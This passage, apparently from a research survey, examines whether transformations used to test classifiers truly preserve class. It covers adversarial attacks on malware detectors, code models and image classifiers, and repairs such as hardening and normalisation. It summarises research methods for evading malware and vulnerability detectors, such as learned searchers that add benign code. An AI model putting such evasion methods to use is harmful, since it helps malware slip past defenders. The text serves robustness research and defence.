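Defenders of the method can reply that a correct transformation set never includes a change to a necessary feature. If replacing "not" changes the label, the replacement isn't an allowed transformation. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), a training method that uses pairs of samples to correct a model, makes the same assumption. The two samples in each pair have the same label and differ only in a spurious attribute.

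This answers the objection about necessary features, but only as it applies to the definition. Errors like the one with "also" come from a faulty list of changes, not from requiring invariance. The reply also avoids classing "amazing" as a shortcut, as Gardner and colleagues' definition would, because replacing the word with "dreadful" usually changes the sentiment.

A list of changes that leave a sample's class intact is harder to write when a feature's role depends on context. Changing "8/10" to "3/10" may leave a detailed, hostile review negative but change the class of an ambiguous one. Including all score changes in the list would be wrong for some reviews, and omitting them would leave a shortcut untested. The list would need a condition for each kind of review, and someone would have to judge which kind each review is.

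The reply doesn't help with the dish or the zip tools' pattern. Both changes preserve the class, so a correct list includes them, and a classifier that passes the test must ignore useful evidence.

Wang and colleagues had to choose which features to ignore in their experiments on identifying a program's author from its source code. Their defence rewrites every program into a standard form before classification, so that variants of the same program get the same answer. It covers 35 of the 42 types of change available to an attacker. They left out moving a function's code to the places that call it, because this can break large projects. They also left out renaming functions and variables to imitate another programmer, because standardising names could "significantly obscure the ground truth".

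Renaming a variable doesn't change who wrote the program, so it meets the rule for an allowed transformation. Wang and colleagues excluded it anyway because names are so useful for recognising authors, and they accepted that an attacker who knows another programmer's habits well enough may succeed. Checking whether a change preserves the class doesn't show how useful a feature is as evidence, so they had to judge that separately.

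## What a changed prediction proves

When a search renames a file and the detector stops flagging the program, this shows that the detector relied on the file name only if two conditions hold. The renamed program must still be malicious, since otherwise the new prediction is correct. The new name, rather than something else that changed along with it, must also have caused the new prediction.

### Why no checker works for every program

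For software, the claim that the class stayed the same usually depends on the original and changed programs behaving alike. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, a result that Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, trace to a 1953 theorem by Rice. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. For any program *P* and input, one can write a program *A* that runs *P* on that input, discards the result and prints "1", and a program *B* that only prints "1". *A* and *B* behave alike exactly when *P* stops on that input, so a procedure that could compare every pair of programs could also tell whether any program stops on a given input.

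The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL, an old business language, into Python and tries to prove each translation equivalent to its original. On 291 programs written by outside programmers, the tool completed a proof for 153, though 37 of those proofs covered only a single run of the program. It verified another 66 in part and found no translation that differed from its original. The remaining 72 failed because the tool could not yet handle everything that real programs contain, which limited it more in practice than the theorem did. It succeeded on 92% of the programs that its developers had written or generated themselves.

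Most researchers use tests instead, as Pierazzi and colleagues do, so their standard of equivalence is only as strict as the tests. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines a meaning-preserving change as one that leaves behaviour the same on every possible input, but in practice accepts a change if a project's own tests give the same results as before.

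In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs, and to return the original if they couldn't do so safely. They ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counted any mismatch as a failure. Between 19% and 35% of the rewrites failed, depending on the model. Of the 933 failures, 202 had passed every test in the existing suites. Larger suites didn't help, as the tests missed about 22% of the faulty rewrites both in a collection with 21 tests per problem and in one with three. If every rewrite without a mismatch also passed its tests, about 7% of those that passed were faulty. The true share could be higher, because the generated inputs can also miss faults.

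*Faultless* (2026) explains that, for decompiled code, unit tests accept some pairs that differ, while checkers that require proof of equivalence reject some pairs that are equivalent. In a search for shortcuts, accepting a faulty variant produces a false alarm, and rejecting a good one can hide a shortcut.

The argument also doesn't require the modified program to behave exactly like the original. A malicious program that prints a different error message is still malicious, so a well-chosen test can check only for the harmful behavior.

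### Audits of supposedly harmless changes

Changes made by fixed rules can alter what code does, even though they ought to be safer than a language model's rewrites. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 code transformations in 28 publications, all presented as preserving a program's meaning. They ran 39 of them on functions from the Devign collection and inspected up to 20 results of each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 had altered what the code does.

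One rule moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the loop. That works when a function has one loop, but in the example a second loop used the same counter, which no longer existed there. A renaming rule did not handle assembly code inside C functions. Both ideas are sound, but their implementations failed on data the developers had not planned for.

The 23 are transformations, not variants, so the number doesn't mean that 59% of the altered functions were wrong. Finding no errors in a sample of 20 also doesn't prove that a transformation is safe, because one that breaks a tenth of all programs would still pass that check about 12% of the time.

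Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had far fewer failures in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. They ran altered test programs, requiring those with known flaws to fail in the same way as their originals and harmless ones to produce the same output. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of the variants passed, and discounting the others lowered the attack success rate by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. About 12% of the cases would not run or gave no reliable result, so nobody knows how many of those were faulty. In *NatGVD* (2025), two of the researchers compared 100 altered files with their originals by hand and found no change in behaviour.

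Changes to text can be much less reliable. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found only 7% of its altered texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense. The results of automatic evaluation were different. The researchers suspect that their method of replacing words was the cause. A language model proposed words that fitted the sentence, but such words can mean the opposite of the ones they replace.

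### Better classifiers attract faulty variants

Almost all of those texts (96%) targeted a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose a share *q* of the variants available to a search have really changed class. Let *a* be the share of valid variants on which the classifier changes its prediction, and *b* the share of faulty ones, where changing it is correct. Among all the changed predictions, the share that are real errors is

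$$\frac{(1-q)\,a}{(1-q)\,a+q\,b}.$$

The table assumes that 2% of the variants are faulty and that the classifier notices every real change of class.

| Valid variants that change the prediction | Changed predictions that are real errors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 33% |

The list is equally good in every row, but a better classifier makes fewer real errors, so faulty variants make up a larger share of those that change its prediction. The models that Duan and colleagues tested changed their predictions on about 98% of the programs, so a few faulty variants hardly mattered. After 15 rounds of retraining, the malware detector that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested failed on only 1.6% of reports, and a few faulty variants could account for many of those failures. An audit of randomly chosen variants would miss this effect, so investigators should check the ones that changed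 the prediction.

A longer chain of changes is more likely to include one that alters the class. If each change has an independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance of at least one in a chain of *n* changes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.1%, that is 1% for ten changes and 63% for 1,000 changes, the smaller budget used in AutoRobust.

### Judging whether a variant looks real

Human judges usually have to check the plausibility constraint that Pierazzi and colleagues set out, because nobody has a formal description of what makes code look natural. A program that scored naturalness would be another classifier, possibly with shortcuts of its own. Duan and colleagues therefore asked 12 experienced programmers to rate 330 pairs of original and altered code. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

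*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that the methods that fooled models most often also tended to produce the least natural code. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) found that several established methods still produced unnatural code. A detector that misjudges such code is still wrong, but it may have failed because the code looked unlike anything in its training data rather than because it depended on the particular name someone changed.

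### When a permitted change alters an image's class

For images, the transformation set usually contains every change that keeps each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. If the limit is too loose, the set includes changes that turn one class into another. A classifier that correctly predicts the new class then fails the test, while one that still predicts the old class passes.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with handwritten digits. For each digit, their program looked for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to work out a small change that might alter the class. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

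| Permitted change (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a small number of pixels | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

One classifier came with a proof that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could push its accuracy on the test digits below 87%. On the program's images at that limit, it gave the original digit 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's labels only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the handmade images. The proof was correct, but it defined accuracy by the original labels, many of which no longer fit the changed images. On the program's relabelled images at the same limit, an undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27%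 for the networks built to resist small changes.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of similarity is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Suppose that, under some measure, every picture of a digit were closer to all other pictures of that digit than to a picture of any other digit. A program could then classify a new picture by comparing it with one labelled example of each digit and choosing the closest.

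Later researchers tried to train for both problems. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the permitted changes to each image into those that keep its true label and those that flip it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested networks on the handmade digits from 2020 in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), and found that ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on those digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

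They then generated 500 more class-changing images for training. An ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when it trained on these images with the generating program's labels, but only to 95.0% with labels from ten people. The most balanced network, trained on both ordinary adversarial examples and the relabelled images, correctly classified 79% of ordinary adversarial examples and 71% of the class-changing digits.

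The problem also affects a standard measure of progress. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes a network that correctly classified 73.7% of CIFAR-10's test photographs under a standard attack, a record when the paper appeared in 2024. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked photographs that the network got wrong. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network. Leaving out the 727 photographs raises the network's score to 79.5%. The human panel was small and came from the research team, but the result suggests that over a quarter of the apparent failures were faulty tests.

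Networks that resist small changes still don't draw the boundaries between classes where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that each made two robust classifiers choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes. The study's four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

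The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The low figure still shows that none of the four consistently agreed with people. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, and participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

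Class-changing alterations also occur in routine training, where developers crop, stretch or recolour pictures to add variety. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that strong alterations can lower accuracy by up to 20% for some ImageNet classes, even though they raise average accuracy. For example, a heavily altered picture of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel.

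### What else changed along with the name

Even when the class has certainly stayed the same, the feature that someone meant to change may not be responsible for the new prediction. Let *x* be the original program's features and δ the intended change. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered program as

$$\varphi(z')=x+\delta+\eta ,$$

where η contains the side-effect features, which had to change to keep the program working. They can raise or lower the detector's score. The same addition can also produce different side effects in different programs, so investigators can't measure η once and subtract it everywhere.

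The toy malware detector shows how this can mislead. After retraining on renamed copies, it gave file names no weight and flagged the malicious program because of its start-up entry and API call. But a start-up entry contains the name of the file it launches. Suppose renaming the file changes the entry enough that the detector no longer recognises it. The score falls from 3.5 to 1.5, and the detector calls the program benign. The search would report that renaming works, although the detector ignores file names.

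Replacing something also both removes old content and adds new content. Rahman and colleagues' random controls help to separate the two effects. Random names removed the originals just as thoroughly but did much less damage, so most of the damage came from adding the opposite-class names.

### Removing a cue or adding contrary evidence

In the original toy detector, either renaming the file or adding the vendor's key alone lowers the malicious program's score from 4.5 to 2.5, below the threshold of 3. After the renaming, only the start-up entry and the API call still count toward a malicious verdict. The original verdict was therefore right but depended on the file name.

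Adding the key leaves the original evidence in place. The detector still counts 4.5 points towards malice, then subtracts 2 for the key. The changed prediction shows that the detector treats the key as a sign of a harmless program, even though any program can write that key and it has nothing to do with being harmless. It doesn't show why the detector flagged the program in the first place, because the key could outweigh good evidence in the same way.

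Both features are therefore shortcuts, but the file name is a shortcut to "malicious" and the key to "benign", so they need different repairs. The detector needs enough other evidence of harm before it can stop relying on the name, whereas it only has to give the key less weight.

Some additions change a prediction without exposing any particular shortcut. For example, a detector might average a suspicion score over all the entries in a program's report and flag the program if the average is above 0.5. Suppose a report has 100 entries that average 0.6. Adding 100 ordinary entries that score 0 lowers the average to 0.3, so the detector clears the program. None of the added entries is a shortcut, and any others with the same score would have had the same effect. The fault is in the averaging, which lets ordinary activity mask harmful activity.

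### Finding the change responsible

A successful variant may contain hundreds of changes, most of them unnecessary. Undoing them one at a time to see whether the original prediction returns can miss changes that matter when several would each have been enough alone. With both changes, the toy program scores 0.5. Restoring the file name or removing the key raises the score to 2.5, which the detector still classifies as benign, so neither change seems to matter. Yet applying either change alone to the original program is enough to change the prediction.

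Investigators can instead look for a smallest set of changes that is sufficient to make the prediction wrong. They undo one change, leave it undone if the prediction is still wrong, and restore it otherwise. They repeat this until undoing any remaining change would bring back the right answer. In the toy example, they end with either the renaming or the key, depending on which they try to undo first, so they should repeat the procedure in several orders. Testing every combination is feasible for ten changes, which have only 1,024, but not for a thousand. Variants with fewer changes are also less likely to include a faulty one that alters the class.

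Sometimes no single change fully explains a changed prediction. Duan and colleagues left out one kind of change at a time and repeated their search. For the model CodeBERT, the average attack success rate was 77.0% with every kind available and 28.9% without renaming, so renaming mattered most. Leaving out the three kinds of structural change separately lowered the rate by 9.9, 7.2 and 5.6 percentage points, or 22.7 in total. Leaving out all three together lowered it by only 13.9, evidently because the structural changes worked partly in combination.

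Matched random changes answer another question, which is whether a different edit of the same size would have worked too. If *T*<sub>f</sub> alters the suspect feature and *T*<sub>c</sub> is a comparable edit to something else, the useful quantity is

$$\Pr\big[h(T_f(x))\neq h(x)\big]-\Pr\big[h(T_c(x))\neq h(x)\big].$$

Hort and colleagues provide a reason to make this comparison. The 16 transformations that passed their inspection changed 49% of the predictions of two vulnerability detectors, which is about as often as two coin flips would differ. The predictions changed about equally often in each direction. The only transformations that applied to every function altered spacing, comments or dead code. Someone who renamed variables and saw half the predictions change might blame the names, when adding blank lines could have had the same effect.

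A good control for the vendor's key would be to add a random key of the same length in the same part of the registry. If only the vendor's key changes the prediction, its content is responsible. If any key changes it, the detector may be reacting to the extra entry.

In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied programs that decide whether two pieces of code do the same job. They wrote 51 edits that preserve the code's behaviour, and compared alternative versions of an edit applied in the same places and the same number of times. Two versions could lower accuracy by similar amounts but cause mistakes on different pairs of code, so the amount of editing doesn't explain which pairs fail. Making more edits didn't always lower accuracy further.

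They also found that some edits shifted the detectors' scores, but the detectors still ranked the pairs well, so moving the threshold could recover some of the lost accuracy. Other edits made it harder for the detectors to tell matching pairs from the rest. A changed prediction looks the same in both cases, so investigators also need to examine the scores.

### The expert work that comes back

Checking whether variants keep their class takes a lot of human effort. Hort and colleagues may have inspected as many as 780 functions to approve 16 transformations. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025), researchers read 381 of 38,692 altered samples, about 1%. Most had kept their meaning, but synonym replacements and character changes sometimes damaged it. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of automatic bug repair, required its team to mark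 the faulty lines again by hand in every transformed program, and a second researcher checked more than a tenth of them.

Nobody can finish this work once and for all, because each new classifier leads the search to different variants.

A computer can undo changes and run matched controls with little help, provided that each intermediate version also keeps its class. This finds an edit that changes the prediction, but someone still has to work out which of the altered features was responsible. If replacing "setup_7.exe" with "notes.exe" changes the prediction, the detector could be reacting to the word, the digit or the length of the name. Further controls can separate these possibilities, but only once someone has thought of them. An expert therefore still has to examine individual features, but only the few that the search has found to affect a prediction.

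## Whether the list can be complete and a repair can last

When a search changes none of a classifier's predictions, the classifier may ignore everything on the list, the search may have missed a change that would alter a prediction, or the classifier may use a shortcut that nothing on the list can alter. Either of the last two could explain AutoRobust's near-zero attack success after 15 rounds.

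### When the search misses something

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of a search that missed a lot. They studied seven detectors of malicious Android apps, using about 225,000 apps from Google's store, a tenth of them malicious. Every transformation on their list adds code from a harmless app and leaves the malicious code alone. They hardened each detector by retraining it over 15 rounds on altered samples that had fooled it. They did this once with a greedy searcher, which always picks the change that looks most damaging at that moment, and once with a searcher trained by reinforcement learning, like AutoRobust's. They then used both kinds of searcher to attack both sets of hardened detectors. The table gives the average attack success rate.

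| Detectors hardened with | Attacked by the greedy searcher | Attacked by the learned searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy searcher | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| Learned searcher | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Among the detectors hardened with the greedy searcher, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the largest ratio between the two searchers' success rates. It failed on 7.8% of samples against a greedy searcher and on 77.4% against the learned one. Both searchers had the same list, so a team with only the greedy one would have underestimated the detector's failure rate about tenfold.

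McFadden and colleagues explain that the greedy searcher keeps returning to a small part of the list, while the learned one tries many different combinations as it learns, and all its successes go into the training data. But hardening a classifier with the learned searcher, which is stronger on average, doesn't guarantee that the classifier will resist the greedy one. One neural network hardened this way failed on 18.2% of samples under the learned searcher and 51.2% under the greedy one.

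A search that tries every listed change can still miss a shortcut if it makes one change at a time and looks only at predictions. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs, including a coloured tint and a patch in the corner. Randomising one shortcut rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured how far the classifier's score moved found all eight. Investigators should therefore record scores as well as predictions.

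### Hardening with half the list

To test how much an incomplete list matters, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again with only half of the transformations. They then gave the searcher the other half in steps of a tenth of the full list. Against detectors hardened with the learned searcher, the learned searcher succeeded on 8.7% of samples when it had only the training half and on 91.3% when it had the full list. Against detectors hardened with the greedy searcher, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. With the full list, then, hardening with the learned searcher instead of the greedy one lowered the success rate by only about five points.

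The withheld changes also added code from harmless apps, so they weren't a new kind of change. The detectors seem to have learned to resist particular pieces of code more than added code in general. A written list can also be complete while the search covers only part of it, as with AutoRobust's four ways of writing names.

Hardening also made the detectors perform worse on unaltered apps in the first month of testing. With the full list and the learned searcher, their mean F1 score for that month fell from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. The score over three years rose slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5. Both three-year scores are poor because malware changes and a detector that nobody updates becomes less accurate. The effect of hardening varied widely between detectors. The random forest lost 1.5 points in the first month and gained 8.3 over three years, while a detector called DRMD lost 10.9 points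 in the first month and 2.2 over three years.

The updates developers make to their detectors in practice can undo a repair. McFadden and colleagues updated detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps. For hardened detectors, these ordinary updates raised the three-year score from 29.5 to 47.9, but they also raised average attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each update included a new round of hardening, attack success was 0.6% and the score reached 49.0. The searchers came from the original training period and did not adapt to the updated detectors, so new ones would probably succeed more often.

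### Training on one change and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, asked whether training with one transformation helps against another. They tested six vulnerability detectors on two collections of code, using 11 transformations such as renaming parameters, inserting code that never runs and removing comments. Altering only the test functions lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points on one collection and F1 by 4.3 points on the other.

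Training on functions altered in the same way recovered 69.0% and 66.2% of those losses. Training on functions altered in a different way increased the losses by 30.2% and 77.5%. The original losses were small, so these increases came to a few points at most. The design may have contributed to them, because Risse and Böhme applied the transformation to every training function, whereas AutoRobust mixed altered and original ones. A model trained entirely on code without comments, for example, would then have to process comments it had not seen in that training.

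Risse and Böhme also point out that Rahman and colleagues, who tried to average out the influence of names, never tested their repair on kinds of change it wasn't designed for.

The detectors in that study are old, but a newer malware experiment supports its finding. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened a Windows malware detector that regularly adapts to new samples, using two kinds of change. The first adjusts the numbers the detector reads, within a small limit, whether or not any program could produce them. The second alters the program file but keeps it working. Before hardening, the first kind succeeded on 100% of samples and the second on 13%. Hardening against one kind lowered its success rate, to as little as 3.2% for the first and 5.1% for the second, but gave no protection against the other.

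The failure in one direction is unsurprising, because AutoRobust's developers had also found that training on impossible reports barely helped. The failure in the other matters less for security, since an attacker needs a working program. Li and colleagues reduced the 5.1% to 3.2% by altering the older training samples too, but malware detection then fell by 32% to 44%, and training took about 77 times as long.

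### Repairs that expose another shortcut

An incomplete repair can also make a classifier worse on some samples. According to Alavi, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that reducing reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on another. The study used variants of ImageNet and pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the class. When Alavi repeated the car test with a standard method that gives extra weight to difficult samples, the method removed the problem with backgrounds but widened the accuracy gap for nearby objects to 16.4 percentage points.

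Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which every cue casts a weighted vote. If a cue matches the label with probability ρ, its weight is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the weight of the features that really define the class. The classifier is right when

$$s_c\ +\sum_{j\ \text{matches}} s_j\ -\sum_{j\ \text{misleads}} s_j\ >\ 0,$$

where the sums include only shortcuts that the transformations leave alone. Training on copies in which a cue varies at random reduces that cue's weight to zero and doesn't change the others.

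Suppose a bird's shape has weight 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2, which correspond to cues that match the label about 95%, 98% and 88% of the time. The totals are:

| Picture | No repair | Watermark varied in training | Background varied in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match the label | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the background misleads | 1 | −1 | 5 |
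| Both mislead | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Varying only the watermark makes the classifier wrong on pictures with a misleading background, which it used to get right. The background's weight is still 4, but the watermark no longer offsets it. The worst total does improve, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of pictures.

Varying only the background, by contrast, is enough for the classifier to get every group right, because the shape now outweighs the one remaining shortcut. A list therefore needn't be complete if it includes the strongest shortcuts. But nobody can measure the strength of a shortcut they haven't thought of, so it's hard to know whether a list includes the strongest ones.

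Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Repairing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and repairing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose, from 66.5% with no repair to 85.8% with the watermark repaired, 93.4% with the background repaired and 98.2% with both. The losses were much larger with the eight artificial shortcuts. Repairing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead the classifier.

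An incomplete list also makes faulty variants more harmful. Alavi deliberately added pictures that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the original label. When the list covered only the background, a 5% share of these pictures lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Wrong labels make the bird a less reliable guide to the class, and the classifier can still rely on an uncovered shortcut instead. With both shortcuts covered, the classifier could handle a larger share of mislabeled pictures.

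### Making variants look alike

Retraining on variants works with almost any list, but it teaches a classifier only about the variants that a search has found. Normalisation, the defence that Wang and colleagues used for recognising programmers, avoids the search. A normaliser *N* gives every variant of a sample the same standard form before classification. For instance, it might rewrite every "for" loop in a program as a "while" loop. For any variant *x*′ of a sample *x*,

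$$N(x')=N(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h\big(N(x')\big)=h\big(N(x)\big).$$

The prediction can't change, however clever the search.

Wang and colleagues compared this with retraining in experiments on identifying which of 204 programmers wrote a piece of C++ code. Their normaliser covered 35 of the 42 types of change. The table gives the accuracy of a neural network.

| Test programs | No defence | Retrained on variants | Normalised |
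|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Altered with the 35 covered changes | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| Altered with all 42 changes | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| Altered with the seven uncovered changes | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

The first two figures in the last column would be equal if the normaliser were perfect. They differ by five points because the team used a fast approximation, as finding the exact standard form takes too long. Both defences lower the score on unaltered programs by about ten points or more.

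The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining because the team used a weakened search for altered programs during training, as the full search was too slow. Even with the weakened search, retraining took more than 20 days, while normalising the data took less than 12 hours. The retrained network was correct about 60% of the time under the weakened search and 25.1% of the time under the full one.

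Testing the normalised network against changes outside the normalisation's guarantee still required a good search. The attack with all 42 changes left the network at 71.5%, while the attack with only seven of them brought it down to 49.9%. The second attack started from the standard form, which the other changes can produce, so the search with all 42 could in principle have done at least as much damage, but it did not.

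Wang and colleagues prove that normalisation and ideal retraining can reach the same accuracy under attack if every change on the list is reversible. Renaming a file is reversible, but adding behaviour isn't if the list forbids removing it. They suggest normalising the reversible changes and retraining for the rest. For a malware report, that could mean replacing every freely chosen file name with a placeholder and retraining to handle added entries. The detector would then lose any useful evidence in the names.

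*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025), a newer system for finding vulnerabilities, uses a related idea. One language model writes queries that extract the lines connected with a possible flaw, and a second model classifies only those lines. This removes between 68% and 91% of the code, depending on the collection, and Lekssays and colleagues report that detection stays steady when someone rewrites the code without changing what it does. But extraction alone doesn't standardise the names in the lines that remain, and if the first model picks the wrong lines, the second may never receive the flawed code.

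### Using only features that the changes can't exploit

A third repair restricts the classifier's input, as in the monotonic detectors that Gimenez and colleagues built, whose malice score can't fall when an attacker raises a feature. This guarantee can reduce detection quality even more than it did with their monotonic trees. With the same 40 hand-picked features, a monotonic neural network reached a detection quality of 69.0%, 20.9 points below an ordinary network. Neither network missed any of the altered malware in the tests, so the guarantee's only benefit was assurance about untested attacks.

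That guarantee depends on attackers being unable to lower the features' values. But one of the 40 features counts the functions a program imports, and someone with the source code could remove some of them. Gimenez and colleagues therefore say the guarantee holds only if people keep the analysis of attackers' abilities up to date.

They also tried choosing the features automatically. Using 1,033 altered samples, they kept only the features in the large EMBER set that the alterations had never lowered. The table compares this method with retraining, using boosted decision trees.

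| Repair | Detection quality | Altered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Retraining on altered samples | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Keeping only features that were never lowered | 93.8% | 100% |
| The same features with monotonic trees | 86.7% | 100% |

Retraining gives the best detection but leaves a few failures. Keeping only the safe features stopped every attack in the test but lost 3.7 points. Only the last row has a proof, which covers only changes that affect the features as the 1,033 examples did.

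Discarding features can waste information. If an attacker can swap one system function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, so neither count is safe to use by itself. Their sum is safe because the swap doesn't change it. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to find such combinations, and it reached a detection quality of 93.0% while catching 96.0% of altered malware.

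They also prove that any detector that resists all the listed changes is equivalent to a monotonic one that uses suitably processed features. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the features people have found so far, not from monotonicity itself. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find better features.

### What learning theory guarantees

All these experiments test classifiers on a limited number of samples. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, prove when success on training samples carries over to new ones. Suppose a learner chooses, from a class of possible classifiers 𝓗, the one whose error under the most damaging listed transformation is lowest on the training data. With enough samples, the chosen classifier *ĥ* satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

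$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\Pr\big[\hat h(T(x))\neq y\big]\ \le\ \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\Pr\big[h(T(x))\neq y\big]\ +\ \varepsilon .$$

In words, its worst error on new data is at most ε above the best that any classifier in the class could achieve. For a finite list, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{d+\log|\mathcal{T}|+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}},$$

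where *d* measures how flexible the class of classifiers is and |𝒯| is the number of transformations, with each combination counted separately.

The list of changes can be long because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. Twenty changes that can each be made or not made give about a million combinations, but the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. Montasser and colleagues contrast this with learning from *k* separate data sources, where the number of samples needed grows in proportion to *k*. Someone who knows the transformations can produce all the variants of a sample from a single original. This is an advantage over methods that compare datasets, but it depends on knowledge that those methods don't assume.

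The theorem assumes that the learner knows the list and that no transformation on it changes a label. It also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the training data, which is hard. Training on every variant instead minimises the *average* error over the transformations, which can be a poor substitute if no classifier handles all of them perfectly.

The theorem assumes a weaker attacker than the one malware detectors face, because its attacker must choose one transformation for all samples before seeing any of them. If each of 1,000 transformations fools a detector on a different thousandth of the samples, the detector's error under any one of them is 0.1%, but an attacker who can choose a transformation for each sample always succeeds.

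A low bound also requires that some classifier in the class does well under the whole list. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three transformations, one of which leaves every available classifier with a 49% error. One classifier has a 1% error under the other two, and another has a 49% error under all three. Both have the same worst-case error, so the learner may choose the second. When it's unclear which transformations belong on the list, Montasser and colleagues suggest aiming instead for a low error under as many of them as possible. A single questionable entry then can't spoil the result, but the classifier may fail completely under the remaining transformations.

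### The defence of a limited guarantee

Defenders of the method can answer that every guarantee depends on assumptions, and that a list at least makes them explicit. Test accuracy also holds only for data like the test set, but developers seldom write down which data that includes. Puli and colleagues proved that when all the samples come from a single setting, further analysis of them cannot remove the need for assumptions.

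A stated list also makes it possible to calculate a limit on the error. Alavi derives one for classifiers of any design. Let *e* be the error on ordinary samples, Γ the largest share of predictions that change under any one type of listed edit, and *b* the share of edits that an audit finds to have altered the class. Leaving aside the allowances for sampling error, the error on edited samples is at most

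$$e+\frac{\Gamma}{1-b}.$$

On the bird photographs, this gave limits of 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The limits cover edits made one at a time and at random, but not combinations of edits, an opponent who picks the worst edit, or shortcuts outside the list. They also assume that the check on edits isn't biased towards some kinds of sample.

An incomplete repair can still make an attack harder. Wang and colleagues' normalised network correctly classified 49.9% of programs altered with the seven changes it didn't cover, compared with 21.1% for the undefended network.

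A repair protects less when an attacker can easily find a change that isn't on the list. McFadden and colleagues hardened a classifier with half of their transformations and withheld the other half. Both halves were the same kind of change, so an attacker could get past the repair with more changes of that kind. An attacker would usually need the program's source code to lower the values of the features that Gimenez and colleagues chose, and people who rent or buy finished malware may not have it.
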